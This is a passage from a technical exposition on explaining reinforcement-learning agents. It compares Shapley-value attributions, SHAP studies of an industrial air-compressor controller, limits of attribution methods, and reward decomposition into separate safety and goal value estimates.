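The 2023 paper's remedy was to score an input by its effect on the return the agent actually earns. The 2025 framework sets this beside two other targets and defines all three in the same way. Behaviour is the probability that the agent chooses a given action, outcome is the return that follows, and prediction is an estimate of that return. For each target, the framework specifies v(C), known as the characteristic function:

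behaviour: π_C(a) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

prediction: V_C = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × V(s′)

outcome: G_C = the expected return from state s if the agent acts by π_C whenever it is in s, and by its normal policy everywhere else

Here, s_C stands for the values of the visible features in state s, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′ given those values. The formulas for behaviour and prediction average an output over all the states the agent might be in. The outcome formula measures the consequences, through to the end of the episode, of the agent acting on the incomplete information.

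For each target, the Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change, features that always contribute equally must score equally, and a feature that never contributes must score zero. If two results are added together, each feature's scores for them must be added too. These conditions determine how to divide the credit among the features, but not which target to explain.

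The self-driving car that follows road signs shows how much this choice matters. At the junction with two equally long routes, the sign reads "right, 10 miles". At the next junction, it reads "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn ends the episode. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10. The direction and the distance happen to have equal scores, so the table lists one number for both.

| Score of each feature | First junction | Second junction |
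|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, both turns earn the same return, so the features have no effect on it. At the second, a car without either feature would turn the wrong way half the time and earn 4 on average instead of 9, so the two features' attributions add up to 5. Over the journey, a map of behaviour would be flat, a map of outcome would rise from zero, and a map of prediction would change sign.

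In tic-tac-toe, the value map can be blank even when the agent is one move from losing. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every position has a value of zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. All nine squares score zero for their effect on the prediction because the estimate is always zero. The opponent's two marks score highest for their effect on the outcome, since an agent that couldn't see them might not block. The highest Q-value on the aircraft's map can fail to show danger for the same reason.

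One input can have opposite signs in two maps at the same step. The 2025 paper follows an agent through a game of Mastermind with a secret code of two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. This clue scores strongly positive for behaviour and outcome because the agent uses it to choose a good next guess. It scores strongly negative for prediction because it leaves the agent in a worse position than a clue of zero, which would have revealed the code at once.

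Prediction maps can still match an agent's choices. In a dice game from the same paper, the agent may re-roll either of two dice, and it wins if they total at least 10 when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores +0.23, and the agent re-rolls the 3. Across all 36 rolls, a die has a negative score exactly when the agent re-rolls it. The scores match the choices because the agent can directly change whichever die is lowering its chance of winning, whereas an agent can't change a no-fly zone.

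### A taxi before and after pick-up

The clearest shift between phases appears in a standard test problem in which an agent drives a taxi around a five-by-five grid. The agent must collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another. It observes the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location (a marked place or "in the taxi") and the destination. It loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for a delivery, and loses a further 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

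Both papers examine an optimal policy in the same two states. In one state, the taxi is driving south to pick up a passenger. In the other, it is driving south to the destination with the passenger on board.

| | Before pick-up | After pick-up |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The passenger's location contributes most, and the destination is slightly negative | The passenger's location and the destination contribute most, about equally |
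| Outcome | The passenger's location contributes a great deal, and the destination is negative | Both contribute a great deal |
| Prediction | The passenger's location lowers the estimate | The passenger's location raises the estimate |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how seeing the destination can appear to make the agent do worse. Suppose the passenger is to the south and the destination to the north. With both hidden, the agent drives south with a probability of 0.3. If it sees only the destination, the probability falls to 0.2, because in many of the states with that destination the passenger is already on board and north is correct. If it sees the passenger's location, it always drives south, whether or not it sees the destination. The destination then scores ½ × (0.2 − 0.3) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.05, and the passenger's location scores 0.75. The destination's negative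 score comes entirely from the case where the passenger's location is hidden, so it doesn't mean that the working agent would drive better with the destination hidden.

The behaviour and outcome scores support the claim that the agent starts to use the destination once the passenger is on board, but the prediction scores couldn't. The passenger's prediction score turns positive because much of the task is done once the passenger is in the taxi. It would turn positive even for an agent that drove a fixed route and ignored the passenger's location, just as y's score changes sign in the small grid where the agent always goes north. An outcome score can change only if hiding the input changes what the agent does and that change affects its reward.

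This is good evidence that the method works, because the rules of the task determine the right answer in advance. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, since Beechey and colleagues calculated the optimal policy directly. The two states also can't belong to one episode, because their destinations differ. A full temporal map would be easy to make, as the task has only 500 combinations of inputs and 16 sets of visible features. Researchers could then test the map by changing the destination mid-episode. If the map is right, the taxi should keep to its course when the change comes before pick-up and turn towards the new destination when it comes afterwards. The agent knows both versions of the observation, so unfamiliarity couldn't explain the result.

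The taxi example also shows that even people who understand a method thoroughly can find a convincing explanation for a wrong score. The 2023 paper reported that the y coordinate contributed more to the return than x did, because an agent that sees x but not y is more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place. In 2025, the authors announced that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. In the corrected results for the state before pick-up, x contributes more. They say the original discussion wasn't entirely wrong, but had considered only some of the combinations of features that go into a Shapley value.

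### Filling in what the agent can't see

All these scores depend on what we assume the agent does when a feature is hidden. The hidden value can be filled in independently of the visible features or only from states that fit them. A slightly larger grid shows how much the scores can differ between these two methods.

The grid has two columns and four rows, but the second square of the left-hand column is missing. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability, moves east if it is on the left, and then goes north to the goal in the top row. Over two typical episodes it visits the bottom left square once and three squares in the right-hand column twice each. The bottom left square therefore has probability 1/7, and each of the other three has probability 2/7.

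The agent normally earns 6 from the bottom left square. If both coordinates are hidden, it goes east with a probability of 1/7. Going north achieves nothing because there is no square there, so it needs seven attempts on average and its return falls to 0. If it sees only y, it knows it is in the bottom row and goes east with a probability of 1/3, for a return of 4. If it sees only x, it knows it is in the bottom left square, because it never visits any other square on that side, and its return is 6. The score of x is ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 4) = 4, and that of y is ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 2.

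Independent filling-in gives different scores. If x is visible and y is hidden, the calculation still draws y from all the agent's visits. In two cases out of seven, the result is the missing square, and in another two it is a real square that this agent never enters. If the policy's output for both squares is "north", x scores 5.3 and y scores 0.7. If its output for the missing square is "east" instead, they score 5.8 and 0.2, so the explanation of a move in a real square depends partly on the policy's output for a square that doesn't exist.

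Filling in from realistic states avoids this, but it requires knowing how often the agent visits each state, not just which states are possible. Seeing x identifies the agent's square here only because the agent never enters the other square on the left. If every episode began in the bottom left square, the agent would visit the four squares equally often, and the scores would fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, even though the policy, the state and the best action would be the same. The height of a curve therefore depends partly on the collection of episodes used to compute it, and two maps are comparable only if they use the same collection.

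This method, called conditional filling-in, has a serious drawback because it can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. The car at the junction steers by the arrow, yet the distance gets half the credit for every turn, because on this journey 10 miles always means right and 2 miles always means left. If the car turned at random whenever it couldn't see the arrow, the scores at the first junction would be 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance. Some researchers prefer independent filling-in because it always gives zero to an input that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks rarely ignore an input completely, and that a change in output means little if it comes from an impossible state.

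That reply is reasonable for the missing square but not for CoinRun. The formulas for behaviour and prediction use the network's outputs only in states the agent visits, so two networks with the same outputs in those states get the same scores. This helps against the kind of manipulation Anders and colleagues demonstrated, where a hidden term changes the gradients but not the agent's behaviour. But it also means that a network that heads for the coin and one that just runs right would get the same scores on ordinary levels if they always moved alike.

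### Approximating the scores with neural networks

Exact scores soon become impossible to calculate as features are added, because n features form 2ⁿ sets and each set may require an average over every state. A game of Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is near the limit. Engineers have applied the standard SHAP package to an industrial compressed-air system. The package reduces the computation by sampling, but it fills in hidden features independently.

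Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the conditional scores instead. They call the method FastSVERL. For behaviour, it has two stages:

1. One network learns the characteristic function. It receives a state with some features replaced by a special marker, and has to predict the action probabilities that the policy gives for the complete state. Many states look the same with features hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is exactly π_C. The marker causes no difficulty because this network, unlike the agent, meets it throughout training.
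2. Another network learns the Shapley values. It receives a complete state and outputs a score for every feature. Training adjusts the scores so that, for random sets of features, their sum matches the change in the first network's output when those features become visible. A final correction spreads any remainder equally over the features so that the scores add up to the right total.

After training, a single pass through the second network gives the scores for any state, so mapping a long episode takes almost no extra computation. Scores for the prediction are computed in the same way. Scores for the outcome require another network to estimate the return when the agent can't see certain features in one particular state, and the researchers have no proof that this network converges to the right answer.

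They measured the error in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also calculate exact scores. For the networks used for the outcome scores, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1. That is small for a return but could matter for a behaviour score like the car's 0.25. Errors also accumulate, since networks trained on an earlier network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

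The largest version of the game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, so one exact explanation would take on the order of 10²² operations. To explain behaviour, the two networks together needed about 1.9 million training updates, roughly the same as with 24 features. Nobody can check the scores at this size, though, and the small, stable training error shows only that the second network had learned to match the first.

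Their example from this version shows how hard it is to judge such scores by eye. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess is CCCB. The later guesses have high scores and the first is neutral. Beechey and Şimşek find this sensible because the later guesses show that the code has one B and three Cs, which they say makes the first guess redundant. However, those guesses leave two possibilities, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue from the first guess rules out CCBC. The neutral score could be an approximation error, or it could be correct for this agent if the later guesses and clues only occur with that first clue in the games it plays. A first test would be to change the first clue and see whether the agent's next guess changes, though the agent might never have met the altered board.

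A variant that needs less computation leaves out the network for the characteristic function. At each training update, it picks one visited state that matches the visible features and uses the policy's output there. In the small version of Mastermind, this halved total training time for behaviour scores and was as accurate as training on exact values. It saved little time for outcome scores. Continuous states remain difficult because a store of past experience may contain few or no matches.

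For agents that see images, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses each Atari image into 16 numbers, then applies the conditional formula for behaviour. The compression makes the calculation manageable, but the numbers have no obvious names, so a curve for one of them would be hard to interpret. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, and its attribution scores were negligible. This is the correct result for behaviour, as with the agent that always goes north, but it doesn't show whether the action was a good one.

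### Hidden inputs and motives

An outcome score is based on the behaviour of a hypothetical agent. In the larger grid, the score of 4 for x depends on an agent that can't see its position and tries to go north, where there is no square, an average of six times before it goes east. A person would try something else after the first failure, and so might an agent trained to cope with a broken sensor. Beechey and colleagues justify using this hypothetical agent by proving that its policy, π_C, is on average the closest possible imitation of the original policy for an agent that sees only the features in C. This makes π_C a sensible standard of comparison, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a sensor failed.

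The calculation also hides the input in only one state. If the taxi takes a wrong turn there, the agent has the input again at the next step and can drive back, so the mistake may reduce the return by only 2 points. An input that the agent needs for many steps in a row can therefore have a low score at each step.

A score can also leave the agent's reasons unclear. In Minesweeper, two unopened squares with mines beneath them had negative outcome scores. The researchers guessed that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. The behaviour scores for both squares were positive, as this implied. But in the preceding state, seeing one of those squares as unopened also made the agent more likely to open it, and its outcome score wasn't negative. There, the same information increased the probability of the best move by much more. According to the 2025 paper, Shapley values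 don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

Even so, it says the taxi's scores after pick-up illustrate "competing goals", to keep the passenger in the taxi and to drop them off. The scores can be explained without competing goals, because the 20 points for delivery are part of the return from the first step onwards, and the agent fetches the passenger to earn them. As with the robot arm, only the information the agent needs has to change between the stages.

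*BXRL* (2026) suggests replacing the return with a measure of any behaviour a researcher wants to explain, which would bring the scores closer to claims about safety. For the robot on the tiled floor, this measure could be the probability of falling into the pit, with a separate calculation for the probability of reaching the dock. The pit's position would probably contribute to both, since a robot that falls into the pit never reaches the dock. Separate scores would show how much the robot's safety depends on seeing the pit at each step, but not how long a detour it would take to stay safe.

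## A compressed-air controller: Shapley values followed through a control schedule

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run a tool manufacturer's air compressors and followed its Shapley values through time. They calculated the values with the standard SHAP package and compared them with the results of two simpler analyses. From these, they conclude that the agent has internalised the plant's safety limits and anticipates demand. The simplest analysis, which varies the inputs and records the output, supports most of what they say about the agent's behaviour, and the Shapley curves add less than they seem to.

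### Three compressors and an 8-bar limit

The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors feeding about 5 cubic metres of tanks and pipes. One runs at a fixed speed, so it is either on or off, and the other two can vary their output. At each five-second step, the agent receives the pressure, a forecast of the factory's air use and the current level of each compressor. It then chooses a setting for every compressor. In the simulation, the pressure p changes according to

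new p = p + p × ΔV / V

where V is the storage volume and ΔV is the net volume of air added during the step. If the factory uses 0.01 cubic metres per second more than the compressors supply, ΔV is −0.05 cubic metres and the pressure falls from 8 bar to 7.92.

The reward is the negative sum of three costs:

R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The energy cost is the electricity used multiplied by a constant price. The pressure penalty is α × max(0, p/p_ref − 1), where p_ref is a reference pressure and α sets the size of the penalty. The switching penalty applies when a fixed-speed compressor turns on and off more often than its manufacturer allows. Each compressor has an hourly allowance of switches, which refills a little at every step.

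As printed, this reward contains no penalty for low pressure. An agent could earn the maximum of zero by leaving every compressor off while the factory ran out of air. The trained agent doesn't do this, so the training probably included something the paper omits, such as a penalty for falling below the reference pressure.

Bezold and colleagues trained the agent in a simulation based on about two weeks of measurements from the factory, then tested it on the recorded demand. On the day they show, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller, kept the average pressure lower and stayed within the 8-bar limit. They leave tests over more days to future work.

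High pressure has two disadvantages for this agent, because compressing air further takes more energy and the reward penalises high pressure. Bezold and colleagues treat the agent's lower output at high pressure as a sign that it respects the safety limit and is aware of energy costs, but either one alone could produce the same behaviour. They varied the penalty weights and found that moderate changes left the general strategy intact, but separating the two explanations would require training an agent without the pressure penalty.

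### A sweep, a gradient and a Shapley value

In the first analysis, the researchers fed made-up states to four agents. One agent controlled a single compressor, and the other three controlled all three compressors, with forecasts of one, three and five steps respectively. The researchers raised the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor while holding the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar.

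At the lower pressures, the agents increased their output as the forecast rose. The response was smooth with one compressor but jumped suddenly with three, much as an operator would start another machine when demand passed a threshold. The sweep shows directly what each agent would do if the forecast changed. However, three of the five pressures are above the plant's limit, so much of the sweep covers conditions the agents should seldom meet.

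In the second analysis, the researchers computed the gradient of the policy's output with respect to each input at 800 random states and averaged the absolute values. Pressure had the largest average for all four agents. For the agents with three compressors, the first forecast value had the second largest, and later forecasts and the compressor levels had little effect. These averages show how strongly the output responds to each input, but not in which direction or in which states.

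For the third analysis, they calculated SHAP values for 120 random states, filling in hidden inputs from a background of another 1,024 random states. Each value is an input's contribution to the sum of the agent's settings for all the compressors. Pressure again ranked first on average, usually followed by the first forecast.

Bezold and colleagues averaged absolute values, so the averages show how much an input changes the output but not in which direction. For the agent with one compressor, pressure's average of 0.374 means that pressure raises or lowers the normalised output by about 0.374, though they describe it as an increase. Their scatter plots for the agent with three compressors and a one-step forecast do show the direction. Pressure's contribution falls almost linearly from positive to negative as pressure rises, while the forecast's contribution increases with the forecast.

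### Where the rankings disagree

For the agent with three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked that value above all three compressor levels. Bezold and colleagues mention this as an exception to the generally close agreement between the two methods but don't investigate it.

A threshold could explain the difference. Suppose the agent's output is 0.2 whenever a compressor's level is below 50 per cent and 0.8 whenever it is above. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so gradients at 800 random states might show hardly any sign of the jump. SHAP compares outputs on both sides of the threshold, so it would give the level a large score. The difference could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single trained agent and 120 test states. Sweeping the level of compressor 1 with everything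 else fixed would show whether there is a threshold, but the published sweeps vary only the pressure and the forecast.

Adding up the settings of all the compressors can also hide an input's influence. If a high level on compressor 1 leads the agent to raise that compressor's setting by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3, the two effects cancel and the level scores zero, even though deciding which compressor should do the work is a large part of the agent's job. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking absolute values for each action separately, dividing them by the normal variation of that action, and only then averaging. The low scores for compressor levels might change under this rule.

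The forecasts are also hard to rank because demand usually changes little in five seconds, which makes successive forecast values nearly interchangeable, like the aircraft's distance and y-coordinate near the exit. Caraker and colleagues compare ranking such inputs to a coin flip. It would be safer to add the signed SHAP values of the three forecasts in each state and rank the forecast as a whole. The combined forecast might then rank above compressor 1 in both analyses.

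The researchers also examined an agent with the same set-up that had trained for only five rounds. Its highest-ranked input was the level of compressor 1, ahead of pressure and the forecast. They called this ranking incorrect and concluded that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned a plausible strategy.

That conclusion is hard to accept. A barely trained network may really respond most to compressor 1, in which case the ranking correctly describes a bad controller. If engineers trusted attributions only from agents they already knew to be sensible, they couldn't use attributions to find out whether an agent was sensible. The same input also ranked unexpectedly high in the fully trained agent. This could be left over from early training or a coincidence. Training several agents from different starting weights would help to decide which.

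An agent may still need an input that has a low average score. Engelhardt and colleagues tested this in six simulated tasks, a lunar lander and five walking or swimming robots. They replaced one input at a time with its average value, ran 100 episodes and compared the agent's return with the input's SHAP importance.

| Task | Correlation between an input's importance and the return without it |
|---|---|
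| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

A strong negative correlation means that hiding the inputs with high scores did the most damage. In the hopper, a one-legged robot, hiding any input was disastrous, whatever its score. In other tasks too, some inputs with low scores were necessary for keeping the robot upright. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP is less reliable where a small mistake can cause a sudden, irreversible failure, which is also where safety matters most.

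Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that the compressor levels may matter more than their scores suggest. They could check this by running the agent through the recorded day with those inputs held at their averages, then counting the extra switches and the times the pressure left its permitted range.

### Shapley values at every step

Researchers have followed SHAP values along a run since at least 2021. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) studied an agent that controls a car's acceleration on a road with changing speed limits. Their "RL-SHAP diagram" plots each of the agent's seven inputs against the distance travelled. Each line is red where the input raises the chosen acceleration, blue where it lowers it and grey where it makes little difference.

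At 270 metres, for example, the car is travelling at 21.7 metres per second and the limit has recently risen to 33.3. The agent's average action is 0.08 on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). The current limit adds 1.45, the car's speed subtracts 0.78 and its previous acceleration adds 0.09. The other four inputs make small contributions that bring the total to about 1, so the car accelerates fully.

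Unlike a plain SHAP curve, this format shows the input and its score together, so readers can see that a change in colour coincides with a new speed limit. But the diagram can still mislead. The two inputs describing the speed limit after next are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues suggest that they matter less to the agent. On this test drive, however, there was never a second change of limit within the agent's 150-metre range, so one input stayed at 150 metres throughout and the other repeated the next limit. The grey may therefore be due more to the road than to the agent.

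Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values at each step of two designed sequences instead of a recorded day. In the first, demand varies at a fixed pressure, and in the second, the pressure rises and falls in waves at a fixed demand. They plotted the SHAP values below the changing input.

In the demand sequence, the forecast's contribution was largest while demand was rising and became negative when demand was low. The other contributions stayed small. In the pressure sequence, pressure's contribution was always positive and grew mainly while the pressure was rising or falling. The compressor levels had low, steady contributions in both sequences. The researchers conclude that the agent adapts its decisions logically to changes over time.

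The first result follows almost entirely from how SHAP works. At every step, the scores add up to the agent's output minus its average output over the background states. If only the forecast changes and the other scores hardly move, the forecast's curve must have nearly the same shape as the output's. For example, if the average output is 0.5 and the actual output rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the forecast's score goes from −0.2 to 0.4. The negative score at low demand means only that the agent is producing less air than average.

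Engelhardt and colleagues warn about this in their time series from the swimming robot. The score for the sideways speed of the robot's front tip falls steeply around step 10 and rises again around step 25. The score changes sign because the robot swims by moving its joint back and forth, so the action changes sign too. The input makes a large contribution throughout, but the fall could be misread as the input becoming unimportant or harmful, and the rise as it becoming helpful.

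The order of the steps in a designed sequence is also arbitrary. If the policy has no memory and the other inputs are fixed, the score for pressure depends only on the current pressure, so running the sequence backwards would reverse the curve. The reported increase during rising and falling pressure would be interesting if it depended on how the pressure was changing, because that would require some memory of earlier steps. Plotting the scores against pressure instead of time would test this, since without memory the rising and falling parts would lie on the same curve.

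The paper calls these sequences closed-loop trajectories, but the researchers held the pressure and the compressor levels fixed, whereas in a closed loop the agent's actions would affect them. A temporal map of an actual day would have 17,280 steps. Seven inputs give 128 sets of visible inputs per step, so 20 background states would require about 44 million runs of the network. That is feasible for a network with two layers of 128 units.

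The "temporal" plots in *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Vi and colleagues, 2025) show SHAP values over training episodes, not over the steps of a single episode. The paper presents a software library for adding safety rules and explanations to agents. It demonstrates the library on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, with a limit on the cart's speed. The paper identifies the dominant line in the plots, feature 0, as the pole's angle. In standard CartPole, feature 0 is the cart's position, so the label is wrong unless the library reorders the inputs.

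People also infer an agent's priorities from similar curves and scores. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning based control strategy optimization*, a SHAP study of an industrial cooling system, concludes that the agent prioritises free cooling, which needs no mechanical chiller, whenever temperatures allow. A fixed rule to use the chiller only when free cooling isn't enough would produce the same behaviour, and the agent's schedule alone can show whether it follows that rule.

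### What the network remembers

The compressor agent may have a memory that its maps don't show. Bezold and colleagues describe the policy as Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. But their list of settings includes a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that stores information from earlier steps, which they say they added to capture how the system changes over time. An agent that uses an LSTM can respond differently to identical readings if the earlier steps differed.

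A hypothetical controller shows how much a map of the current inputs could miss. Its memory m keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds 10 per cent of the current demand. The output is 0.2 times the current demand plus 0.8 times m. Raising the current demand by 1 immediately raises the output by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If demand stays at the higher level, the total increase approaches 1. The map would show the 0.28 but not the remaining 0.72, which would come from demand at earlier steps.

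Memory is useful to the compressor agent because the switching penalty depends on how often a compressor has switched recently, but the inputs listed in the paper contain only its current level. Without memory, the agent couldn't distinguish a compressor that had just used up its switching allowance from one that had been running steadily. So the information most relevant to one of the three costs may be missing from every map in the paper.

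The paper doesn't state what the agent's memory contained when the researchers calculated the scores. A randomly generated state has no history to fill that memory. If they reset the memory each time, the scores describe an agent that has just started up. If they left something in it, the scores depend on those contents.

A simple test would be to bring the agent to the same readings by two routes, one with frequent switching and one without, and compare its settings. If the settings were always identical, the policy would be Markovian in practice and the maps would lose nothing by leaving out memory. If they differed, the memory should have its own curve, much as Greydanus and colleagues did for the memory of their Atari agents.

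### Where the background comes from

The sign of a SHAP value depends on the states used as background. Suppose a controller's output falls by 1 for every extra bar of pressure. At 7.9 bar, pressure scores +0.2 if the average background pressure is 8.1 and −0.2 if it is 7.7, even though the controller and its action are the same. In the designed sequence, pressure always had a positive score, although high pressure had a negative one in the scatter plots, possibly because the sequence stayed below the background average.

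The size of the background is less of a concern, because 1,024 states are plenty by the standard of Engelhardt and colleagues' findings. They found that even five states could give usable scores. With random sampling, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of states, so using four times as many halved it. Choosing representative states by clustering usually worked better than random sampling.

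Engelhardt and colleagues drew their states from the agent's own episodes, whereas Bezold and colleagues generated theirs at random. Random states can combine readings that would never occur together, such as no demand in five seconds and full demand in ten. For this reason, Liessner and colleagues used a recorded test drive instead of random inputs. Recorded states don't remove the problem completely, because SHAP still mixes values from different moments when it fills in hidden inputs. Filling them in conditionally, based on the visible inputs, as Qian and colleagues do, would avoid this.

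For the compressor agent, the natural background would be states from the two recorded weeks of its own operation. A positive score for pressure would then mean that the current pressure leads the agent to produce more air than usual, which an engineer could understand.

### The same score for opposite responses

Even with a good background and a controller that has no memory, an engineer can't reliably use a SHAP value to predict what would happen if the pressure rose. Theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues explain why for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sums of the scores for each function.

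This example has one input, pressure, and three invented controllers. The current pressure is 7.9 bar, and the background consists of the other four pressures, all equally likely. With a single input, the SHAP value is the current output minus the average output over the background.

| Pressure | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 bar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7.9 bar (current) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
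| 8.0 bar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8.2 bar | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8.4 bar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| SHAP value at 7.9 bar | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

A and B have the same score, but A produces less air as the pressure approaches 8 bar and B produces more. A and C respond identically around 7.9 bar but have opposite scores, because C behaves differently at pressures far from the current one. The score combines the response near the current pressure, which the engineer wants to know, with outputs at distant pressures.

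In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for classes of models, such as neural networks, that can combine any local response with very different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an engineer has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output will rise. If the rule detects a rise at least 80 per cent of the time for every network where there is one, then for some networks without a rise it gives a false alarm at least 80 per cent of the time, or arbitrarily close to that. Guessing "rise" at random 80 per cent of the time would offer the same guarantee. The paper also reports experiments in which such methods often did little better than guessing.

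This result describes the worst case. If an engineer already knows that the response is nearly linear, a positive score for low pressure does indicate that the output will fall as the pressure rises. The scatter plots suggest that the compressor agent's response is roughly linear. But those plots combine scores from many states, so they work partly as a sweep, and no single score could have shown that the response was linear.

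The plain gradient at 7.9 bar has the correct sign for all three controllers. It is −1 per bar for A and C and +1 per bar for B. Averaging absolute gradients, as Bezold and colleagues did, would remove the difference between A and B. No gradient at 7.9 bar could show that C produces far more air once the pressure is well above the limit.

A sweep shows all of this, because its results are the columns of the table. It takes five runs of the network and needs no background or rule for dividing credit. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. Comparing the compressor agent's five curves at the same forecast shows how the agent responds to higher pressure, and following one curve shows how it responds to higher demand.

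A sweep shows the controller's response only for the values at which the researchers fixed the other inputs, and it covers one decision, not what happens to the pressure afterwards. To see how the response changes under other conditions, Bezold and colleagues would need to repeat their sweep with different compressor levels and, if the LSTM is active, different histories.

The researchers could also use sweeps to create a conflict like the robot's choice between a short route and a safe one. Suppose the pressure is just below 8 bar and the forecast shows a surge in demand. Starting another compressor early would protect the factory's supply, but could push the pressure over the limit if the surge came late. They could increase the forecast surge until the agent started the compressor, then repeat this at other times in the recorded day with the same pressure and compressor levels. The results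 would only support a claim that the agent's priorities had shifted if the size of the surge needed to start the compressor changed.

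## Separate value estimates for safety and for the goal

A more direct way to find out which aim is behind an action is to split the agent's value estimate by kind of reward, with one estimate for safety and another for the goal. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The method needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, as many rewards already are.

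### One Q-value for each part of the reward

With two parts, the Q-value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_goal(s, a)

Each part of the Q-value is the expected discounted sum of one kind of reward, and the agent still takes the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions by subtracting one action's Q-values from the other's, part by part. The differences add up to the agent's overall preference.

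Suppose an aircraft can turn or fly straight. It loses 200 points if it enters a no-fly zone, but the flight continues, and future rewards are not discounted. When the aircraft is beside the zone, flying straight carries a 10 per cent risk of entering it, while turning avoids the risk but lengthens the route. Later, the zone is behind the aircraft and a turn points it at the exit.

| | Turn | Fly straight | Difference |
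|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the zone: safety | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Beside the zone: goal | 150 | 153 | −3 |
| Beside the zone: total | 150 | 133 | +17 |
| Past the zone: safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past the zone: goal | 182 | 180 | +2 |
| Past the zone: total | 182 | 180 | +2 |

Beside the zone, the safety estimate determines the action, because the agent would fly straight without it. The goal estimate determines the action once the agent is past the zone. The goal estimate is much larger at both steps, but only the difference in its value between actions affects the choice. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measure an estimate's influence by how far the preferred action would shift if they removed that estimate from the sum.

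When a reward has many parts, Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce the list of differences to the fewest needed to justify the choice. If the differences are +8, +6, +1, −9 and −2, the disadvantages total 11. The reduced list keeps the +8 and +6, which together outweigh that total, and the −9, which is enough to outweigh the +8 alone.

In the aircraft example, the agent turns for safety at one step and for the goal at another, which is similar to what Mehmeti and colleagues concluded from their saliency map. But a point of safety is worth exactly one point of progress at both steps. When an agent maximises a fixed sum, the relative weight of its aims stays the same throughout an episode, though its circumstances can affect which aim determines its action.

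In some agents this weight is an explicit number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where the cost counts safety violations and d is the permitted amount. Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit. With λ = 5, the agent should give up as much as five points of reward to avoid one unit of cost. Such agents usually learn separate estimates of reward and cost anyway, so researchers can compare actions without building new ones. A trained network only approximates this trade-off, however, so the rate it applies in practice may still vary from state to state.

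### Estimates that match the agent's policy

The parts explain an agent's choice only if they predict what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore train each part c towards the target

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest total in the next state, s′. They prove that these estimates converge to the correct values if the program stores a separate number for every state and action. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the same rule to train a separate network for each part of a robot's reward.

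An older method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent cared about nothing else. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared it with their own method in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. Reaching the treasure ends the episode. Their method learned the best route, and its parts almost exactly matched values that the researchers calculated from the rules. The HRA agent reached the square below the treasure, then kept moving right into the edge of the grid until the episode ended.

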